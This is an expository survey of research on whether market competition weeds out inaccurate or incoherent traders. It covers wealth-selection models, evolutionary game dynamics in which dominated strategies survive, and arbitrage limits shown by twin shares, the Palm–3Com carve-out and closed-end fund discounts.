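In *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, Majumdar (2026) shows that an investor who is sometimes too optimistic about growth and sometimes too pessimistic can lose everything in the long run and still affect how people value payments in the distant future. This can happen even in a standard model that meets the second condition. Whether her share of consumption vanishes depends on the sum of her squared errors, while her influence on a bond's price depends on the sum of the errors themselves up to the date when the bond matures. If she errs by +1 and −1 in turn for 100 periods, her squared errors add up to 100, but her errors add up to zero.

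### Separating risk from timing

In the standard model, a single number sets both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. Recursive preferences, which economists often use, let these two attitudes vary separately. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that with these preferences, the trader with less accurate beliefs can survive, or even dominate, under a broad range of plausible assumptions.

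QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture, breaks the result down into three effects. Suppose that the economy's output has a volatility of 2 percent a year, and an optimist overestimates its growth by half a percentage point. Let risk aversion be 5 and the elasticity that measures willingness to shift consumption over time be 1.5. When the optimist is nearly broke, the accurate trader's beliefs set prices. She then borrows heavily and invests 3.5 times her wealth in the risky asset:

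- The extra return for bearing risk adds 0.50 percentage points a year to her wealth growth, relative to the accurate trader's.
- The volatility of such a large position subtracts 0.23 points.
- She saves more because she expects a high return, which adds 0.56 points.

When she is close to ruin, her wealth grows on balance about 0.84 percentage points a year faster than the accurate trader's, so she recovers. He would also recover if he were close to ruin, so both survive. With standard preferences, the three effects can't vary independently. They add up to the difference in relative entropy, and only the more accurate trader survives.

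Both traders can survive only if their risk aversion exceeds 1 divided by the elasticity. People who meet this condition prefer to learn about an uncertain future sooner rather than later. Many economists assume such preferences to try to explain share prices, so this exception is harder to dismiss than the contrived example with a single asset.

### How long selection takes

Even where the accurate trader is certain to win, it may take a very long time. Suppose one trader's wealth grows faster than another's by *d* a year on average, and the difference between their yearly results has a standard deviation of *s*. If the years are independent, after *T* years the better trader's expected lead is *dT* and the standard deviation of that lead is *s*√*T*. The lead exceeds two standard deviations when *dT* > 2*s*√*T*, which gives

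T > (2s/d)²

If the gap is 1 percent a year and the noise is 20 percent, this takes (0.40/0.01)² = 1,600 years. After a century, the worse trader still has a 31 percent chance of being ahead. Doubling the gap or halving the noise cuts the time to 400 years. In the earlier contest between A and B, B's lead takes about 1,500 tosses to become this clear.

Selection is also slow in models with realistic numbers. Yan calls it "excessively slow" even when investors have identical preferences and the irrational one is certain to lose out eventually. In QuantEcon's example, one trader overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points in an economy whose output has a volatility of 2 percent. The probability that the accurate trader is ahead is 76 percent after 200 years and 99 percent after 2,000. No investor, fund or set of trading rules lasts that long, so we can learn little from these theorems about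 which long-term investors own the market today.

Selection can be much faster among traders who make many small bets. If a trader makes 100 independent bets a year instead of one, with the same total edge and total stake, the yearly noise falls from 20 percent to 2 percent and the wait falls from 1,600 years to 16. Competition should therefore sort professional short-term traders more reliably than people who hold a few shares for decades.

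New traders may also arrive faster than selection removes the old ones. The physicists Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Doyne Farmer model a market in which traders die at a constant rate and newcomers have random beliefs. Survivors keep giving extra weight to the latest event, so disagreement never ends. *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, a 2026 review, explains that successful bold bets make a few traders temporarily very rich, and the price reflects their beliefs rather than the true probability. This follows partly from the model's assumptions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), a comment on the model, points out that the model defines the true probability as the plain average of everyone's beliefs. A price that weights beliefs by wealth will therefore usually differ from it.

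*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Disciplined traders profit from the errors of emotional traders, who benefit from the disciplined traders' presence, and the two types coexist. But Zhang assumes these benefits rather than deriving them from prices, so the model shows only that coexistence is possible.

### Traders who learn

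Most of the traders discussed so far hold fixed beliefs. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) study traders who learn in different ways. They measure each trader's regret, which is how far the logarithm of his wealth falls below the logarithm of what he would have had with the best fixed division of his money, chosen in hindsight. A trader survives only if his regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant.

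This is a demanding standard. Computer scientists usually consider a learning algorithm successful if its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because its regret per round then shrinks to zero. But if two traders start with equal wealth and one's regret exceeds the other's by the logarithm of the number of rounds, after a million rounds he has one millionth of the other's wealth.

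If the rival is a Bayesian who starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, his regret stays below a fixed limit on average, and he drives out the algorithm. If the list omits the true hypothesis, he settles on the closest one. Even if it is very close, he keeps losing a little each round, and the algorithm eventually drives him out. The time this takes rises steeply as his error shrinks. Against a rival with bounded regret, halving a trader's error makes him last about four times as long.

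Easley and colleagues also consider a Bayesian who has the truth on his list but sometimes gives new evidence slightly too much weight and sometimes slightly too little, with errors that average out to zero. He never settles on the truth, and any trader who does will drive him out. Of all the results in this literature, this comes closest to showing that markets select against incoherence, since a coherent agent updates by Bayes' rule. But he loses money because his forecasts keep missing the true probability, and the perfectly coherent Bayesian whose list omits the truth is driven out too.

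### Accurate beliefs or coherent choices

Most of the models that Blume and Easley survey contain only coherent traders, so we can learn from them which coherent traders get rich, but not whether markets remove incoherent ones.

An observer could not identify the incoherent traders from their forecasts alone. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for turning past events into forecasts is consistent with Bayesian updating from some initial belief. A gambler who thinks tails is "due" after three heads is coherent if he started out believing that coins tend to even out. He will lose money because that belief is wrong, like the trader with the election tickets.

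It can be hard to tell whether a trader's beliefs are wrong, because, as Kogan and colleagues note, incorrect beliefs are mathematically equivalent to unusual preferences. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time bets exactly like someone who knows it is fair but gets 1.2 times the usual utility from money after heads and 0.8 times after tails. If a trader who bets this way loses money, the market may be weeding out a bad forecaster or a well-informed person with unusual preferences.

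The survey describes one direct test of incoherent traders, in which Scott Condie models people who prefer known odds to unknown ones. These traders hold a set of possible probabilities and judge each portfolio by whichever is worst for it, so no single expected utility function describes their choices. If total output carries no risk, such a trader can refuse to bet. He then survives alongside a coherent trader who knows the odds, but has no effect on prices.

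If total output is risky, someone has to bear that risk. If the incoherent trader refuses it, the coherent one earns the reward for bearing it and drives him out. If he accepts some of it, he behaves as if his worst-case probabilities were his real beliefs, and he is driven out like any other bad forecaster. Condie assumes that the true probabilities lie inside the trader's set, and Dindo and Massari cite later work by Ani Guerdjikova and Emanuela Sciubba in which such traders do survive. So this kind of incoherence hurts a trader only when it leads to bad bets.

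The same distinction is sharper in the 1992 model, where wealth depends on how traders bet, whatever their reasons. Suppose one trader makes the inconsistent Allais choices when offered millions, but divides his investments according to the true probabilities. Another trader is perfectly coherent, knows the same probabilities and values every dollar equally, so he puts everything on the ticket with the best expected return. The first time that ticket fails to pay, the coherent trader loses all his money to the incoherent one.

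## Whether evolutionary dynamics eliminate dominated strategies

Most results on wealth compare coherent traders with different beliefs. Evolutionary game theory offers a more direct test of whether competition removes incoherence. It models a large population in which people use different strategies and the more successful ones spread. A coherent person never knowingly uses a strictly dominated strategy, one that always earns less than some alternative. Viossat (2011) suggests that the rule against playing such strategies is the most basic idea in rational game theory. If competition fails to remove even these, we can hardly expect it to remove subtler incoherence.

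### The replicator equation

In a population game, each strategy's payoff depends on how many people use each of the available strategies. Let xᵢ be the share of people using strategy *i*, Fᵢ its current payoff, and F̄ the average payoff in the population. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)

The replicator dynamic began as a model of natural selection, in which payoffs stood for numbers of offspring. If 20 percent of people use a strategy that earns 0.3 more than average, its share rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per unit of time.

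Now suppose that strategy *j* always earns at least *d* less than strategy *i*. Dividing each equation by the strategy's share gives its percentage growth rate, and the average payoff cancels when we subtract one from the other:

d/dt log(xⱼ/xᵢ) = Fⱼ − Fᵢ ≤ −d

The ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the better strategy's share therefore shrinks toward zero. If the payoff gap is always 0.1, an even split becomes 1 to 100 after log(100)/0.1, or about 46, units of time. The proof works even if the mix of strategies in the population never stabilizes, but some people must be using the better strategy at the start.

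Ethan Akin proved this result in 1980. In 1992 Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang, building on work by John Nachbar, extended it to any process in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates.

### Strategies that only a mixture dominates

A random mix of strategies can earn more than another strategy against every opponent, even when no single strategy in the mix does. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) adds a fourth strategy, D, to rock-paper-scissors. Among the original three, a win pays 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Each of them earns 0.1 against D, while D earns 1.1 against each of them and 0 against itself. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal chances earns about 1.12 on average against any of the three and 0.1 against D, which is more than D earns in each case.

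D survives anyway if people inherit single strategies and reproduce in separate generations. Whenever D is rare, the population cycles in ever wider swings until nearly everyone plays one or two of the original strategies. The average payoff is then at most about 1.09, so D, which earns 1.1, becomes more common. D dies out only if rock, paper and scissors start in exactly equal numbers.

Samuelson and Zhang showed that D dies out in continuous time. It can survive in discrete time because shares multiply from one generation to the next, just as the gambler's wealth did from toss to toss when he bet half of it each time. A strategy whose payoff swings between 2.35 and almost nothing therefore grows more slowly than its average payoff suggests, while D earns a steady 1.1. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, prove that one condition is sufficient,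 and essentially necessary, for eliminating every strictly dominated strategy: whenever a mixture earns more than a single strategy, the strategies in the mixture must also grow faster on average.

Dekel and Scotchmer show that D also disappears if people can inherit the mixture itself. But D survives against people who appear more rational. Suppose that some people always play D and the rest, whom Dekel and Scotchmer call optimizers, choose the best reply to what everyone did in the previous period. The optimizers all make the same choice, so they tie whenever they meet. If each group is half the population, a D player earns 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and an optimizer earns 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. D players earn more than optimizers when D players are in the minority and less when they are in the majority, so the population settles at half and half. The optimizers fail to foresee that the other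 optimizers will switch too.

### A slightly worse twin

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) report in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that a strategy can also survive when a single alternative always earns more. Their main example is rock-paper-scissors where a win earns 1, a tie earns 0 and a loss earns −2. They add a fourth strategy, twin, which is the same as scissors except that it always earns *d* less.

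In what economists call the Smith dynamic, people sometimes consider a strategy picked at random from the full list, and switch to it with a probability proportional to what they would gain. Suppose 20 percent of people play rock, 60 percent paper, 10 percent scissors and 10 percent twin, and *d* is 0.1. Rock then earns −1.0, paper −0.2, scissors 0.2 and twin 0.1. A paper player would gain 0.4 by switching to scissors and 0.3 by switching to twin. A rock player would gain 1.2 by switching to scissors and 1.1 by switching to twin. When all the switches are added up, scissors gains users at a rate of 0.49 and twin at 0.39.

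Most players who switch to twin are leaving a much worse strategy, so the small difference between twin and scissors barely affects them. Some twin players then switch to scissors, but only at a rate of 0.01 in this example.

Being rare even helps twin grow faster relative to its share. If only 1 percent of people played twin and 19 percent played scissors, twin would still gain users at a rate of about 0.40 per unit of time, which is 40 times its share, compared with 2.5 times for scissors. This can't happen under the replicator equation, because people find a strategy only by meeting someone who uses it, so few people switch to a rare one.

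Twin survives only because the population keeps cycling. When paper is common, people switch to scissors and twin. Rock then becomes profitable, then paper, and each time paper becomes common again, more people switch to twin. If the population settled down, nobody would have a reason to leave rock or paper, and the remaining twin players would gradually switch to scissors.

Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated how large the penalty *d* can be before twin's share stops regularly reaching a given level:

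| What people compare a new strategy with | 10 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own current payoff (the Smith dynamic) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| The population's average payoff | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

These penalties are large for a game where a win earns only 1. Twin does better when people compare its payoff with their own, because those doing badly will accept almost any improvement.

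### How general the result is

Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem covers every process that meets four conditions:

- Continuity: a small change in payoffs or in the population causes only a small change in how people switch.
- Positive correlation: while the population is changing, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.
- Nash stationarity: the population comes to rest only where nobody could gain by switching.
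- Innovation: if the best strategy is one that nobody uses, some people start using it.

For any such process, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy keeps at least some fixed share of the population forever, from most starting points. The theorem doesn't cover the replicator equation, because people who only copy others can't discover an unused strategy. It also doesn't cover a process in which people switch to the best strategy whenever they get a chance to reconsider. Nobody then switches to a dominated strategy, so the dominated strategy's share shrinks exponentially toward zero. But this process violates continuity, because a tiny change in payoffs can change which strategy everyone switches to, and people would need extremely accurate information to behave this way.

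Adding a little direct search to copying is enough to let a dominated strategy survive. Hofbauer and Sandholm combine nine parts of the replicator equation, which models copying, with one part of the Smith dynamic, which models direct search. In a game where a loss subtracts 1.1 from a player's payoff, a strategy survives even though it is identical to another except for a slightly lower payoff. Under the replicator equation alone, the ratio between two identical strategies' shares never changes, so even a tiny disadvantage eventually eliminates one of them. Direct search pushes identical strategies toward equal shares, so a tiny disadvantage only slightly reduces the worse strategy's share.

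The theorem proves that dominated strategies can survive, but not that this is common. Hofbauer and Sandholm had to design an unusual game that keeps the population's mix of strategies changing in order to cover all such processes at once. They agree that anyone who notices that a strategy is dominated should avoid it, but reply that people in a large, complicated game may not know the payoffs of every strategy and so may never make the comparison. This seems right for many financial products. An investor who leaves a bad fund for a decent one may never learn that a third fund holds the same assets as the second and charges less.

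### Whom people copy

Copying alone can also preserve dominated strategies. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) point out in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that the replicator equation assumes each person meets one other person at random and then decides whether to imitate them. Someone might instead meet five people, of whom one uses strategy A, two use B and two use C, and consider each of the three strategies equally. A then gets a third of the consideration, although only a fifth of the people use it. Copying can therefore favor rare strategies, as in this example, or common ones, as when people follow the majority.

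In their simplest example, one strategy always earns 1 and another always earns 0.8. Each person gets two tries at meeting someone who uses the other strategy, and on finding one, copies that person with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. Suppose a third of people use the worse strategy. They find a user of the better one with probability 8/9, so they switch at a rate of 1/3 × 8/9 × 1 = 0.296. The other two thirds find a user of the worse strategy with probability 5/9, so they switch at a rate of 2/3 × 5/9 × 0.8, which is also 0.296. The share using the worse strategy therefore stays at a third indefinitely. With two tries, the worse strategy dies out only if it earns less than half as much as the better one.

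This example assumes, implausibly, that people never compare the new payoff with their own. If they switched only to strategies with higher payoffs, the worse strategy would disappear from any game with two strategies, but it can still survive in larger games. Mertikopoulos and Viossat simulate a case that could describe three investment funds. The first earns 1 in rising markets and 0 in falling ones, the second does the opposite, and the third matches the second but charges an extra 0.05. Markets alternately rise and fall, and investors make up to four attempts to meet someone in a different fund, switching only if that fund is currently doing better. On average, the third fund keeps about 20 percent of investors, or about 10 percent if the extra charge is 0.10.

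When people follow the majority, a dominated strategy that starts out popular can spread to nearly everyone. Alchian thought that managers copied conventional markups and advertising budgets partly to avoid blame, and copying a practice because it is conventional helps preserve it even if it is bad. This weakens the case for relying on imitation to correct firms' mistakes.

### Weak domination and constant mutation

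A weakly dominated strategy never does better than the alternative and does worse only in some situations. It can survive even under the replicator equation, because those situations may become rare. In the ultimatum game, for example, one person proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A strategy of rejecting low offers loses money only when someone makes a low offer, so it can survive if all offers are generous.

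Suppose that a low offer is worth 1 and that the share of proposers making one starts at half and shrinks as 0.5 × e^(−t/2). Over all future time, people who reject low offers lose a total of 1 relative to those who accept them. If the two groups start out equal in size, the ratio of rejecters to accepters falls only to e^(−1), or 0.37, so 27 percent of people still reject low offers in the long run.

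A strictly dominated strategy can also survive because people keep adopting it by mistake. If 0.1 percent of the population switches to it at random per unit of time and it earns 0.1 less than the alternative, its share levels off at about 1 percent. With a payoff gap of 0.01, it levels off at about 11 percent. Hofbauer and Sandholm's condition of positive correlation rules out this trivial kind of survival, but it may matter a good deal in real markets, because inexperienced traders keep arriving.

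### When opponents can see a player's preferences

In these models people mostly use fixed strategies or simple rules. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a different approach, in which people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but those preferences may not match their material payoffs, such as money or offspring. Preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common.

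A distorted preference can raise a firm's profit, as the two firms from the earlier example of spiteful behavior show. The price is 100 minus their total output, each unit costs 10 to make, and each firm makes 30 units and earns 900 before fixed costs. If the first firm's manager overestimates the profit on each unit by 9 and the rival knows it, the manager makes 36 units and the rival cuts its output to 27. The first firm then earns 972, more than it would under a manager who judged profits correctly. If the rival didn't know about the bias, it would keep making 30 units. The overconfident manager would then make 34.5, and the firm would earn only about 880.

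*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that some bias raises a player's payoff in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions and can observe one another's preferences. A player who already maximizes his payoff loses very little by deviating slightly, while his opponent's reaction can have a much larger effect. In the example, if the first firm overestimates profits by 1, it loses about 0.4 through its own choice of output and gains about 10 through the rival's. The paper concludes that selection does not lead to payoff maximization in such games and presents this as a reply to Alchian and Friedman.

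Everyone can end up worse off as a result. In a similar model, Heifetz and colleagues find that overconfidence spreads until the whole population is overconfident to the same degree. With the numbers used here, each manager would overestimate profits by 18, make 36 units and earn 648 instead of 900.

Their result depends on players being able to influence one another. A wheat farmer's overconfidence doesn't change how much other farmers grow, so it only costs him money. The result is also evidence against payoff maximization but not against coherence, because the biased manager maximizes a consistent objective that differs from the firm's profit.

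Biased preferences lose most of their advantage when opponents can't see them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes the common conclusion of this literature as weak support for payoff maximization when people meet at random and can't observe one another's preferences. The effect of partial observation is harder to assess. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which biases survive even though players see each other's preferences with some error. In a general analysis published in 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that even a rare signal could upset an otherwise stable outcome if it fully revealed the opponent's preferences. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every outcome in which each player would lose by changing course alone is stable, however often players receive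 the signal. Biases should therefore matter more in negotiations between a few well-known firms than on a stock exchange where orders are anonymous.

### Wealth, copying and learning

The replicator equation exactly describes how traders' shares of wealth change if they reinvest what they earn and no money moves between them in other ways. The payoffs in the equation are then growth rates. If two funds hold the same assets but one charges 1 percentage point a year more, the expensive fund is certain to fall behind, because both have the same good and bad years. But if they started with equal wealth, the expensive fund would still take about 460 years to fall to one hundredth the size of the other.

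Clients who change funds may speed up the expensive fund's disappearance or prevent it. If they compare the two funds directly, the expensive one can disappear within a few years. If they choose from a list or ask a few friends, they may keep joining the expensive fund, and it may never disappear. We can't determine from the theorems alone which outcome is more common, because that depends on how clients search.

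The equation can also describe one person learning by trial and error, with the shares representing how often she uses each strategy. Dekel and Scotchmer noted in 1992 that nobody had worked out this interpretation formally. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin later derived the equation from a model of reinforcement learning. But the equation eliminates dominated strategies only if the learner scores strategies by their payoffs. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) study an agent that plans by multiplying payoffs by the logarithms of its opponent's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Because these logarithms are negative, higher payoffs produce lower scores, and the agent abandons a strategy that is always best. This result has little bearing on markets because the model describes planning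 rather than competition.

Some learning algorithms used in practice avoid dominated strategies, and others don't. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define an algorithm as domination-avoiding if it almost never takes an action that has done worse than some particular alternative in nearly every past round. Multiplicative weights, which gives more weight to actions that have earned more, is one such algorithm. When all players use domination-avoiding algorithms, they almost entirely stop playing dominated strategies, and then any strategies that become dominated once those are gone. But low regret, meaning doing nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, does not guarantee that an algorithm avoids dominated strategies.

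Q-learning, which weighs future rewards as well as immediate ones, is not domination-avoiding either. Nisan and Zerah discuss experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs typically captured about 70 percent of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly. Each could have earned more in a given round by undercutting the other, but it had learned that price cuts led to lower profits later. An observer who saw only one round could therefore mistake a patient, coherent agent for an irrational one.

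## How long visible mispricing lasts: twin shares, carve-outs and closed-end funds

In some evolutionary models, a bad strategy survives because the people using it never compare it with a better one. Professionals in financial markets make such comparisons for a living and can profit from other people's mistakes. If competition corrects errors anywhere, it should correct them when two shares with claims on the same money trade at different prices.

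These cases also avoid a common problem in testing whether prices are right. Nobody can observe a share's fundamental value, so an economist who calls a price wrong has to assume a model of the right price, and that model may be wrong. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. Lamont and Thaler (2003) point out in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that nobody needs a model to know that identical assets should have identical prices.

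### Two shares in one business

In 1907 the Dutch company Royal Dutch and the British company Shell agreed to run their businesses as one but keep separate shares. They divided the income 60 to 40 in Royal Dutch's favour, so Royal Dutch's shares should together have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell's.

Prices often strayed far from this ratio. According to de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009) in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, Royal Dutch ranged from about 30 percent too cheap relative to Shell to about 22 percent too expensive between 1980 and 2002, with an average gap of about 10 percent. They studied all 12 such pairs that lasted at least a year in that period, and every pair deviated from its ratio by more than 15 percent at some point.

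Economists described the problem in print in 1990, but the gaps remained. *Examples of Dual Listed Companies and Puzzles in their Pricing* (2003), part of a Reserve Bank of Australia study, reports an average price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell of 9.5 percent in 1980–1995 and 8.5 percent in 1996–2002. That gap fell to 4.7 percent in the last three years or so of the data, but the gap between the two Unilever shares, another Anglo-Dutch pair, was still about 8 percent in those years.

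Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, looked for explanations other than mispricing. They considered voting rights, currency movements, the timing of dividends and several other differences, and found that only taxes could explain some of the facts. De Jong and his coauthors doubt that taxes matter much, because the gaps hardly moved on days when the shares paid dividends. They also found nearly the same gaps between twins that both traded in New York, in dollars and at the same hours.

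Movements in the local stock market did help to predict the gaps. When the London market rose relative to Amsterdam, Shell tended to rise relative to Royal Dutch, although both had a claim on the same oil. The mood of local investors could explain this, but so could rules about what they may own. Lamont and Thaler note that Royal Dutch was in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Shell was not. Funds that copied the index had to buy Royal Dutch even when it was more expensive than Shell.

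### Betting that the twins will converge

In 1997 Royal Dutch was 8 to 10 percent too expensive relative to Shell. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, bought about $1.15 billion of Shell and sold the same amount of Royal Dutch short (Roger Lowenstein, *When Genius Failed*, 2000). In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and the fund lost heavily on other bets and had to raise cash. By then Royal Dutch was about 22 percent too expensive. The fund had correctly identified the cheaper share, but it lost money because it could not wait for the gap to close. A move from 9 to 22 percent costs about 12 percent of the amount on each side, or nearly $140 million.

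To see how much waiting matters, de Jong and colleagues simulated a simple rule for all 12 pairs. A trader buys the cheap twin and shorts the expensive one when the gap reaches 10 percent, and closes the position when it narrows to 5 percent or when time runs out. After trading costs, the results were:

| Longest time the trader can wait | Positions | Share that lost money | Average return per month |
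|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 288 | 49% | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 31% | 1.06% |
| 1 year | 127 | 9% | 1.18% |
| No limit | 112 | 0% | 1.24% |

The bottom row looks slightly better than it should, because the simulation ignores positions that were still open when the data ended. The longest completed wait was about five years, or almost nine under a stricter rule that closed positions only when the gap had narrowed to 1 percent.

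The gap could also widen before it closed. Between the Unilever shares, it grew from 10 percent in January 1980 to 39 percent in August 1981, and it did not fall below 5 percent until May 1983. With a limit of one year, the strategy earned about 8.6 percent a year more than its exposure to general market risk would justify, but its returns had a volatility of 31 percent. The ratio of the two is 0.28, compared with about 0.42 for American shares since the 1920s, so the trade on its own earned less per unit of risk than owning the market.

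An investor with a diversified portfolio would have found the trade more attractive, since its gains and losses had little to do with the market's. But spreading money across several pairs of twin shares would have helped less than one might expect, because the gaps at Royal Dutch/Shell and Unilever had a correlation of 0.86 and so tended to widen together.

The best evidence that waiting was the obstacle comes from companies that decided to merge their twin shares into one. Once they announced this, arbitrageurs knew roughly when the prices had to meet. The gap fell from 9.2 percent to 0.1 percent in a day at Dexia, a French and Belgian bank, and from 8.3 percent to 0.3 percent in two days at the insurer Zurich. Traders must have already known about these gaps, since the announcements contained no new information about which twin was cheap. Royal Dutch and Shell announced the merger of their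 shares in October 2004 and completed it the following July.

### A company worth less than nothing

In March 2000 the American network company 3Com sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, to the public in what is called a carve-out. 3Com planned to give its remaining Palm shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year, about 1.525 for each 3Com share. Anyone who bought a 3Com share was therefore buying 1.525 Palm shares plus a piece of a profitable company with more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

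On the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. The implied value of everything else 3Com owned, which traders call the stub, was

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63.16 a share

or about −$22 billion in total. A share can't be worth less than zero, so an investor who wanted Palm should have bought 3Com. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* explained this to their readers the next day, yet the stub stayed negative for more than two months.

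The obvious trade was to buy one share of 3Com and short 1.525 shares of Palm, but Palm shares were hard to borrow. 3Com could not lend its 95 percent of Palm, and individual investors, who seldom lend shares, held much of the rest. Brokers and institutions also generally agree not to lend newly issued shares straight away.

Traders who did find Palm shares to borrow paid high fees. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, obtained records from a large broker that charged about 25 percent a year in April and about 50 percent after early May. They also calculated from option prices an implied fee that averaged 41 percent from mid-March to early May. By March 17 Palm had fallen to about $55 and the stub had risen to about −$16. At 41 percent a year, borrowing 1.525 Palm shares until November would have cost about $23. This would have used up the $16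 gap and $7 of whatever the rest of 3Com turned out to be worth.

The gap closed as more shares became available to borrow. Short sellers had sold 19 percent of Palm's publicly traded shares by the first monthly count and 45 percent by the second. The figure reached 148 percent in July, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it again. But the stub turned positive only after May 8, when 3Com announced that it would hand over the Palm shares on July 27. As with the twins, setting a firm date closed the gap after months of publicity had failed to.

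Lamont and Thaler found 18 carve-outs between 1996 and 2000 in which the parent had announced that it would give away the rest of the subsidiary. Six of the parents, including Palm's, had clearly negative stubs. All six were technology companies, and five of the stubs stayed negative for at least two months.

### Who bought Palm?

The high cost of borrowing Palm shares explains why arbitrageurs didn't correct Palm's price, but not why anyone paid that price. Cherkes and his coauthors defend the buyers. A Palm share bought on the open market could earn its owner a lending fee, while one held inside 3Com could not, so the two were not identical. 3Com might also have cancelled the planned spin-off.

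The lending fee can't be the whole answer. If Ann lends a share to Bob and Bob sells it to Carol, Ann earns the fee, but Carol earns nothing unless she lends the share too. However many times this repeats, someone ends up holding each share without lending it. Lamont and Thaler point out that in Palm's case, these people owned shares worth up to $2.5 billion.

Cherkes and colleagues accept that this needs explaining and suggest that investors who owned Palm directly distrusted 3Com. On March 21, owning Palm through 3Com was about 17 percent cheaper than owning it directly, if the rest of 3Com was worth $4 a share. A buyer who saw a 30 percent chance that the spin-off would be cancelled, and thought 3Com would then waste 57 percent of Palm's value, would have expected to lose about 17 percent (0.30 × 0.57) by owning Palm through 3Com. That buyer would have been indifferent between the two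 ways of owning it.

These beliefs are gloomy but possible, but they don't explain the first day's prices. At that day's close, buying Palm through 3Com was about 45 percent cheaper, so even a buyer who expected to lose everything if 3Com canceled would have needed to put the chance of cancellation at 45 percent. Distrust of 3Com also can't explain why people bought Palm shares when options offered the same thing for less. On March 17 an investor could use options to lock in a purchase of Palm in November for 23 percent less than the share price, whether or not 3Com kept its promise.

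Some buyers probably didn't know about the cheaper routes. Others may not have cared, because they meant to sell within days. On average, 38 percent of the available shares in the six overpriced subsidiaries changed hands each day, against 7 percent for their parents, though trades between dealers inflate both figures. As with any bubble, we can't tell from the price how many buyers were confused and how many were speculating.

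### When a correct bet loses 99 percent

Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002), in *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, collected 82 cases from 1985 to 2000 in which a company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30 percent of them, the link between the two companies ended before the mispricing was corrected, usually because of a takeover. In November 1999, for example, Cordant Technologies offered to buy the shares of its subsidiary Howmet that it didn't already own. Howmet's shares jumped, and an arbitrageur who had shorted them would have lost 25 percent in one day.

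How long a trade would last was also unpredictable. The median was 92 days, but the shortest lasted one day and the longest 2,796. Even among the trades where the mispricing was eventually corrected, roughly one in ten earned less than safe bonds would have.

A trade could also ruin an arbitrageur even if it eventually worked as planned. In December 1998 the retailer Creative Computers sold a fifth of its online auction business, Ubid, and promised to give the rest to its shareholders. On December 9 the stub, Creative's market value minus the value of its remaining Ubid shares, was worth −$28 million. An arbitrageur who borrowed as much as the rules allowed could expect to make 45 percent in six months. Two weeks later the stub had fallen to −$766 million. Each time it fell further, his broker would have demanded more cash, and he would have had to close part of his position at a loss.

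Mitchell and colleagues calculate that he would have lost 26 percent of his money by December 18, then 84, 91 and 63 percent of what remained on the next three trading days. An initial $100 would have shrunk to about 39 cents. Prices then converged, and Creative Computers handed over the shares in June as promised. The remaining 39 cents would have grown by 150 percent, to about $1.

A trader who had kept a large cash reserve, or had put only a little of his wealth into the trade, would have made a profit, though one much smaller than 45 percent. Mitchell and colleagues find that mixing such bets with ordinary shares or other kinds of arbitrage greatly reduces the danger, and they doubt that any fund would specialize in them. Much as with the Kelly rule, traders who see the same error can fare very differently depending on how much they stake on it. Here competition would have removed the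 arbitrageur who bet heavily and left many of the people who were overpaying for Ubid in the market.

### Funds that trade below the value of their assets

A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of shares or bonds and has a fixed number of shares of its own, so investors who want to leave must sell their shares to another investor. The fund regularly publishes its portfolio's value, called net asset value. Discounts of 10 to 20 percent to this value have been common, which means a share backed by $100 of assets would sell for $80 to $90 rather than the $100 we might expect.

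New closed-end funds usually start at a premium to net asset value and then fall to a discount. The discount varies a good deal over time and from fund to fund. It disappears when a fund liquidates and pays out its assets, or when it becomes an ordinary fund that redeems shares at net asset value.

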